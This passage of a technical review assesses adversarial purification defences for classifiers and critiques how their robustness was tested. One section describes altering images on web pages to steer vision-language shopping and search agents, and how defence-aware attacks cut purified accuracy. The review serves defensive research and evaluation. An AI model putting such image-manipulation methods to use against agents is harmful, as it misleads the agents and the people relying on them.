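The coarse version comes from denoising with strong noise, which removes more of the attack but also more detail. The fine version comes from weak noise and keeps more of both. If a pixel is 0.40 in the coarse version and 0.50 in the fine one, and γ is 1.5, TARO's target is 0.55, which is beyond the fine version's value. In one experiment, accuracy at 8/255 was 87% with γ at 1.5 but fell to 56% with γ at 3, probably because the formula exaggerates what remains of the attack when γ is that high.

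When AutoAttack was run through the whole process, TARO fell from 88.3% to 71.1% and lost its lead over Score-Opt, an older purifier that uses one noise level at a time and scored 74.2%. The difference between them is within chance on 128 images. But Score-Opt had scored only about 65% in the main comparison, where the attack used a simplified gradient, and its better result under a supposedly stronger attack is a warning sign. Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against random purifiers, so TARO's 71.1% may still be too high.

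A version of TARO with a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.5% accuracy in the AutoAttack test. It also kept 90.1% under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, which reduced DiffPure to 0% in the same comparison. The learned model seems to account for most of this robustness, because the older purifier that introduced it scored 85.4% there without TARO's two noise levels. The low-frequency test used only 64 images, and all these results are self-reported. DiffPure's original evaluation also included careful attacks on the complete system, but its measured accuracy fell by 28 points when someone else supplied better gradients.

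*PurSAMERE*, another 2026 purifier, was tested with the identity version of BPDA. A good score on that test is weak evidence of robustness, because DiffPure keeps about twice as much accuracy under BPDA as under exact gradients.

### What explains the robustness that remains

An ordinary classifier has 0% accuracy against adversarial perturbations of size 8/255, and MagNet also had 0% accuracy under a white-box attack. DiffPure still has about 40%, and researchers disagree about why.

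The original explanation is projection. According to a formula that Kassis and colleagues take from Xiao and colleagues' work on DensePure, an ideal reverse process returns an image x̂ with a probability proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −‖x̂ − x‖² / 2σ² )

where p is the density of natural images, x is the input and σ² is (1 − α)/α. The output should therefore be a natural image close to the input. Kassis and colleagues reject this account because the formula assumes a perfect score network, and an attacker can exploit the errors of a real one. Their attacks fit that view but don't prove it, since an output can be perfectly natural and still be one that the classifier mislabels.

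Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), argue that randomness is the main cause. Nie and colleagues had found early evidence for this. When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. But they used adjoint gradients for both, and those may simply have worked better on the deterministic version. With Lee and Kim's gradients, the gap was much smaller. At t* = 0.1 the random process scored 44.8% and a deterministic one 37.2%, and at t* = 0.2 they scored 50.4% and 51.3%. (Both versions still add random noise at the start.)

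Randomness may make the purifier unpredictable, so that the attacker can't prepare for the noise the defender will draw, or it may smooth the classifier by averaging its predictions over many noisy versions of the image, as certified denoising does. Smoothing could explain the 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured, but unpredictability can't, because an average over 50 purifications hardly varies from one repeat to the next.

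A third candidate is compression, meaning that the purifier shrinks the difference between two inputs even when it draws the same noise for both. Nie and colleagues' Gaussian example allows a calculation. If natural images have variance v in some direction, the random process multiplies an attacker's change in that direction by

v / (v + σ²)

which is the same factor as for the best denoiser. Working through the deterministic process in the same way gives the square root of this factor. With σ² at 0.115, as in DiffPure, and v at 0.01, the random process shrinks the change to 8% of its size and the deterministic one to 28%. Switching off the randomness therefore also weakens the compression, and the comparison between the two processes can't show which of them mattered. Compression would also explain the success of the low-frequency attack. If v is 1, the random process leaves 90% of the change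 in place.

### Purifying what AI agents see

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested diffusion purifiers on a newer kind of system, AI agents that shop or search on a person's behalf. These agents often work from images of web pages, and anyone who supplies a picture to a page can alter it to influence the agent. The researchers ran images through several purifiers before passing them to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The model answered questions about text in photographs and chose products from simulated shop pages with five items each.

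The first obstacle was that the diffusion model handles images of 256 by 256 pixels, and shrinking a photograph to that size makes small text unreadable. With a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, shrinking lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Cutting the photograph into overlapping tiles and purifying each at full size reduced the loss to 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 random purifications, and to 10.8 points when it averaged four.

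Against oblivious attacks within 8/255, the tiled purifier worked well. On 126 attacked photographs, accuracy was 87.6% with it and 22.8% without.

The changes to the shop pages were much larger, up to 64/255, and were applied to the photo of one wrong product. People could see these changes but still recognised the products. Under oblivious attacks, the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of pages with the purifier, and on at most 40.0% with simpler filters, such as JPEG compression, that reduced clean accuracy no more than the purifier did. Each purification took only four runs of the diffusion model, or about one second, so speed is less of an obstacle than it was for DiffPure.

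Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise to the areas that the model attends to most, but removing the extra noise made no clear difference. Another purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each image needs. It kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while a fixed noise level that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate barely rose on attacked photos because the attack's changes looked like ordinary content.

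When the attacker knew about the defence, JPEG compression fell to 8.3% and the tiled purifier to 57.5%. A version with more noise outside the attended areas kept 80.8%, but it lowered the score on clean images by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. Lin and colleagues describe these figures as upper bounds. Their adaptive attack averaged over two random draws per step, while the attacks by Lee and Kim and by Du and colleagues used 20, so a stronger attack may well lower the figures further.

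## 2019 to 2026: autoencoder defences after MagNet

Diffusion models now dominate research on purification, but they are slow. An autoencoder cleans an input in a single pass, so researchers have kept proposing new autoencoder defences, most recently for text recognition and radio. The new networks are often much better than MagNet's, but most of their published results are from tests against attacks that don't take the autoencoder into account.

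### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds randomness to the internal code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives

z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is fresh random noise with standard deviation 1. The training loss adds a penalty to the reconstruction error for each number in the code:

½ · (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

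The penalty is 0 when μ is 0 and σ is 1. It rises to 2 if μ is 2 and σ is still 1, and to about 1.8 if μ is still 0 but σ is 0.1. The codes therefore stay noisy and close together, which forces the decoder to turn similar codes into similar images. Defenders hope that the decoder will produce a natural image even when an attacker has disturbed the code.

An ordinary VAE may still reproduce the attacker's changes, as *MAD-VAE* (2020) points out. In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) therefore trained a VAE to turn attacked images back into clean ones, as Gu and Rigazio had done with a plain autoencoder. They report that it is more accurate than Defense-GAN, and 50 times as fast because it doesn't have to search for a code. *PuVAE* (2019) also uses class labels and takes its adversarial examples from attacks on the classifier.

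Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, cleaned images patch by patch, so that one network could handle images of any size. Against moderate to severe attacks, their method roughly matched or beat JPEG compression at its best quality setting. They also argued that a VAE's randomness makes it harder to attack. The randomness is weak protection, because the formula for the latent code z lets gradients pass through the random draw during training, and an attacker can use the same gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT).

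### Masked autoencoders

A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) turned one into a purifier called MAEP. They added a loss that penalises differences between the cleaned version of an attacked image and the original.

Chen and Lu's main concern is the damage that purifiers do to ordinary images. On ImageNet, MAEP's output differed from the original by the equivalent of about 5 brightness levels per colour value, compared with about 14 for DiffPure. They also found diffusion purifiers sensitive to unusual colours. Classifiers often train on images with altered colours, but diffusion models usually don't, so a diffusion purifier may "correct" an oddly coloured image that the classifier could already handle. MAEP was less sensitive. A version trained only on CIFAR-10 also beat diffusion purifiers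 trained on ImageNet at cleaning ImageNet images.

Chen and Lu tested MAEP against non-adaptive attacks, which they consider the practical setting. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well MAEP withstands an attacker who targets it. MAEP's faithful reconstructions could even help such an attacker. Lee and Kim had found that keeping a diffusion purifier's output closer to its input raised clean accuracy but made the purifier easier to attack.

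### DISCO

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, argued that a defence should only need to repair each small neighbourhood of an image, without modelling the whole image, because an attacker's small changes leave the overall scene intact. DISCO's encoder computes 64 numbers for every pixel. A small decoder then predicts each pixel's clean colour from the numbers for a 3-by-3 block around it. DISCO is trained on pairs of attacked and clean images.

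DISCO has only 1.6 million parameters, and it outperformed earlier defences on ImageNet after training on less than 0.5% of the dataset. Because it trains on attacked inputs, it could damage clean images by subtracting an attack that isn't there. Chen and Lu simulated this mistake by applying attacks in reverse to CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary classifier labelled 89.94% of them correctly, compared with 95.16% on the unaltered images, so the mistake is fairly harmless.

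Under AutoAttack, DISCO beat the best earlier results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 17 to 19 percentage points. But the comparison gave DISCO a large advantage, because these attacks were oblivious, while the adversarially trained models on RobustBench had faced attacks on the complete system.

Ho and Vasconcelos also tested DISCO with BPDA. In Lee and Kim's comparison on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, DISCO had 47.18% accuracy under BPDA but 0% when the attack used DISCO's own gradients. DISCO is a differentiable network, so the attacker did not need BPDA's approximation, and testing with it overestimated DISCO's robustness.

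Ho and Vasconcelos proposed chaining several copies of DISCO, partly to make attacks more computationally demanding. Training the defence requires memory for one copy, but an attack on K copies requires gradients through all of them. This demand grows only in proportion to K, and five copies would have only 8 million parameters. An attacker may not need to use every copy. *Keep It Real* tested a similar idea by compressing and restoring each image 50 times with JPEG. The extra rounds mostly obscured the gradient, since accuracy was 67.92% under an attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds but 7.10% under one that used a single round.

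### TopoReformer: recognising text

*TopoReformer* (Kumar, Aravinthakashan and colleagues, 2025) is a defence for software that reads text from images. Its first autoencoder has an extra loss based on topology, the study of how shapes connect. For each batch of training images, the loss penalises differences between the distances that determine how the images link up into clusters and the corresponding distances between their codes. A VAE then adjusts the autoencoder's output to suit the classifier. All the training uses clean images.

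Some of the MNIST tests were too weak to be informative. For FGSM and PGD, Kumar and colleagues used MagNet's limits of 0.005 and 0.01, at which the undefended classifier still scored above 96%. A strong C&W attack was a better test, cutting the undefended classifier's F1, a score similar to accuracy, to 4.3%. The defence raised it to 75.2%.

They also ran three adaptive attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the defence:

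| Attack | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| EOT | 9.19% | 28.32% |
| EOT and BPDA | 36.59% | 44.26% |
| BPDA | 81.14% | 84.46% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the topological loss makes the defence stable against EOT. More likely, the attacks with EOT did not work properly. EOT with a single random draw is the same as not using EOT, so adding it to BPDA should never make the best available attack weaker. An attacker could use BPDA alone and succeed more than 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues do not say whether any attack used gradients through the actual autoencoders, which might succeed even more often.

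For real text recognition, the TopoReformer paper tested five models against an attack that disguises its changes as a watermark. The attack had full access to the recognition model, but the paper describes no version of the attack adapted to the defence. Without its VAE stage, TopoReformer reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to between 44% and 88%, depending on the model.

### Object detection with a one-layer autoencoder

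In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a very small autoencoder in front of YOLOv5, a network that finds objects in pictures and draws boxes around them. They measured how well YOLOv5 detected objects with mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the right objects and placing the boxes accurately.

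The attack added Perlin noise, a pattern that graphics software uses to imitate natural textures. It required no gradients or knowledge of either network. On 999 pictures containing vehicles, the noise lowered mAP from 0.289 to 0.164, and the autoencoder raised it only to 0.170, recovering about 5% of the loss. The autoencoder slightly lowered a stricter version of the score, which counts only accurately placed boxes, probably because it blurred fine detail.

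The team acknowledges that it did not test gradient attacks or an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. The result is poor even without such an attacker.

### Choosing radio beams

High-frequency mobile networks send data in narrow beams, and the base station has to choose the right beam for each phone. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) simulated this task in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, using a classifier that chose among 128 beams based on 13 measurements of signal strength. They trained a VAE on attacked and clean examples to restore measurements that an attacker had altered.

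The attack took one step along the classifier's gradient. At the strongest setting, the change had the same L2 norm as the measurements. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 4.7% without the defence and to 72.4% with it. Training the classifier and VAE together raised the defended accuracy to 85.4%.

The paper defines the attacker as knowing the classifier but "blind to the defense", although its results table labels these attacks "white-box". No attack took gradients through the VAE. A second attacker knew neither the defence nor the classifier and had to train a substitute classifier. The defence did better against this attacker, with 87.3% accuracy at the strongest setting before the joint training.

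### Identifying radio signals

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, protected a classifier that identifies which of 24 methods a transmitter is using to encode data in a radio wave. Their denoiser borrows its training from a recent image generator. It learns to recover a clean signal x from the mixture

t · x + (1 − t) · noise

for values of t between 0 and 1. To clean a signal, the defender runs the network once and tells it which t to assume. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85, which treats the signal as mostly clean. Unlike DiffPure, the method adds no noise of its own.

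With this setting, the system was 70.0% accurate on clean signals and 42.3% accurate under PGD with a limit of 0.1. Liu and colleagues report that it beat adversarial training under every attack they compared, and that it trained in 1.21 hours on a GPU, while adversarial training took 14.68 hours.

The paper does not state whether the attacker knew about the denoiser, and it reports no attack designed to defeat the denoiser. The results look like those of attacks on the classifier alone. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.7% at the same limit, higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack includes a version of PGD and is normally stronger. The most damaging attack, a version of PGD with momentum, reduced accuracy to 34.6%. Momentum helps adversarial examples transfer to other models, so it would be especially useful to an attacker who had ignored the denoiser. If the attacks did ignore the denoiser,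 the comparison with adversarial training is as uneven as DISCO's was.

### What these tests can support

*Trans-defense* (Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) combined a denoiser with a classifier retrained on its output. It reported 83.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The best adversarially trained classifiers reach about 75% at only 8 levels, though under a stronger attack. A white-box result of 83% would therefore have been a major advance, but the score is misleading because the paper reports no attack on the denoiser and classifier together.

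None of these five recent papers clearly reports an attack that uses gradients through the complete defence. Their results show how the defences perform against particular attacks, most of which did not take the defence into account, so the defences' white-box accuracy is unknown. Five papers are too few to establish how common it is to test defences this way, but they show that the practice continues years after Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found adaptive attacks in nearly all the new defence papers they surveyed.

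### Learned compression as counter-evidence

*Keep It Real* (August 2025) is the best evidence that an autoencoder-based defence can keep some robustness under a serious attack. Its researchers tested image-compression models, which are autoencoders trained to describe a picture in few bits. Their training loss has the form

loss = bits needed + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion measures how far the output is from the original, while realism measures how closely the outputs as a group resemble natural images, whether or not each one matches its original. A high β makes the decoder more likely to add plausible detail, such as new leaf texture where compression has removed the original.

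The researchers put each model in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which had about 80% clean accuracy on its own. They then ran several attacks, including PGD through the complete system and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compression. These are the accuracies at a limit of 4/255, in percent, with ten steps for both PGD attacks:

| Compression model | Clean | Oblivious PGD | PGD through the system | BPDA with an imitation |
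|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7 | 48.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
| JPEG | 70.3 | 65.7 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| HiFiC | 61.5 | 59.5 | 11.8 | 24.0 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0 | 44.9 | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7 | 59.8 | 35.9 | 47.6 |

Hyperprior is one of the weakest defences, although it looks almost invulnerable to PGD through the system. Its gradients are useless to the attack, and replacing them with random noise made no clear difference. The oblivious attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which is a clear sign of obscured gradients, and BPDA reduced accuracy to 1%. DISCO looked strong under BPDA, but an attack using its own gradients broke it, so a tester needs to try both BPDA and the defence's own gradients.

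CRDR with high realism was much harder to break. More attack steps lowered its accuracy, but with diminishing returns, from 20.8% after 100 steps to 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. With low realism, accuracy after 400 steps was 7.7%. The high-realism version also had higher clean accuracy, but that explains only part of the gap, because it kept 31% of its clean accuracy while the low-realism version kept 17%.

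The researchers credit realism for the difference. Realistic output avoids the artefacts that confuse classifiers, and the invented detail may hide the attacker's changes. CRDR is good evidence for this because one network can run at different realism settings, and robust accuracy rose steadily as realism increased. But realism is not enough by itself, since HiFiC also trains for realistic output and PGD cut its accuracy to 11.8%.

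They also argue that high realism doesn't work by obscuring gradients. The loss was about equally irregular around attacked images at both realism settings, and accuracy fell to 1.3% when they raised the limit to 16/255. However, the loss was about six times as irregular as for the bare classifier. Gradients taken at a different realism setting also worked slightly better than the defence's own, with accuracy after ten steps at 34.5% rather than 35.9%. They accept that CRDR still obscures gradients to some extent, so a better attack could reduce accuracy below 19.2%.

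A realistic image can also be misclassified. The attacks on CRDR changed the details it generated, but the output still looked natural. Defense-GAN had the same weakness. Perfect realism would therefore not remove every adversarial example, although the researchers suggest it would be an ideal defence.

Even this relatively strong result is far below what adversarial training achieves. The researchers tested eleven robust ImageNet classifiers, which had 58–71% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Adding CRDR lowered each one's accuracy by four to six percentage points. CRDR's main advantage is speed. It cleans 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes more than an hour. The researchers did not test diffusion-based compression, which produces the most realistic images, because it would have required too much computation.

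### When a less informed attacker is a fair assumption

An oblivious attacker is a reasonable model for some threats. For example, someone may spread adversarial images made for a popular public classifier without targeting a particular company's system. A defence that stops those images is useful even if a determined attacker can get past it.

The assumption is harder to justify for an attacker who studies one system. Khan and colleagues argue that attackers will rarely know exactly how a base station processes its signals. But they also give the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, because it may be public or follow a standard design. A widely used denoiser could become public in the same way. Their less informed attacker already has the clean data needed to train a substitute classifier, and could use the same data to train copies of the VAE, which has only about 2,400 parameters.

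Whether a reformer outperforms a robust classifier depends on how often attackers know about the defence. Suppose a reformer gives 85% accuracy against oblivious attacks and 0% against informed ones, while a robust classifier gives 60% against both. The reformer does better on average only if fewer than about 29% of attacks are informed. A defender seldom knows that share, and it may rise once the defence starts to block attacks. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

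A defender who assumes an oblivious attacker would need evidence that real attackers do not adapt to the defence, such as records of past attacks on similar systems. The defence should also outperform simple filters, which can stop many oblivious attacks too.

A defence that assumes a gray-box attacker, who does not know its parameters, needs to be tested with the attack that defeated MagNet. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on their own copies of MagNet, then used them against the original. A defence's accuracy on such examples shows how much protection its secret parameters provide.

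Attacks such as SPSA need only the system's outputs, so secret parameters offer little protection if the attacker can submit unlimited inputs and see detailed scores. Query limits would need a separate test, with an attacker allowed as many queries as a real user. A white-box test is still necessary because it measures the accuracy that would remain if the parameters leaked.
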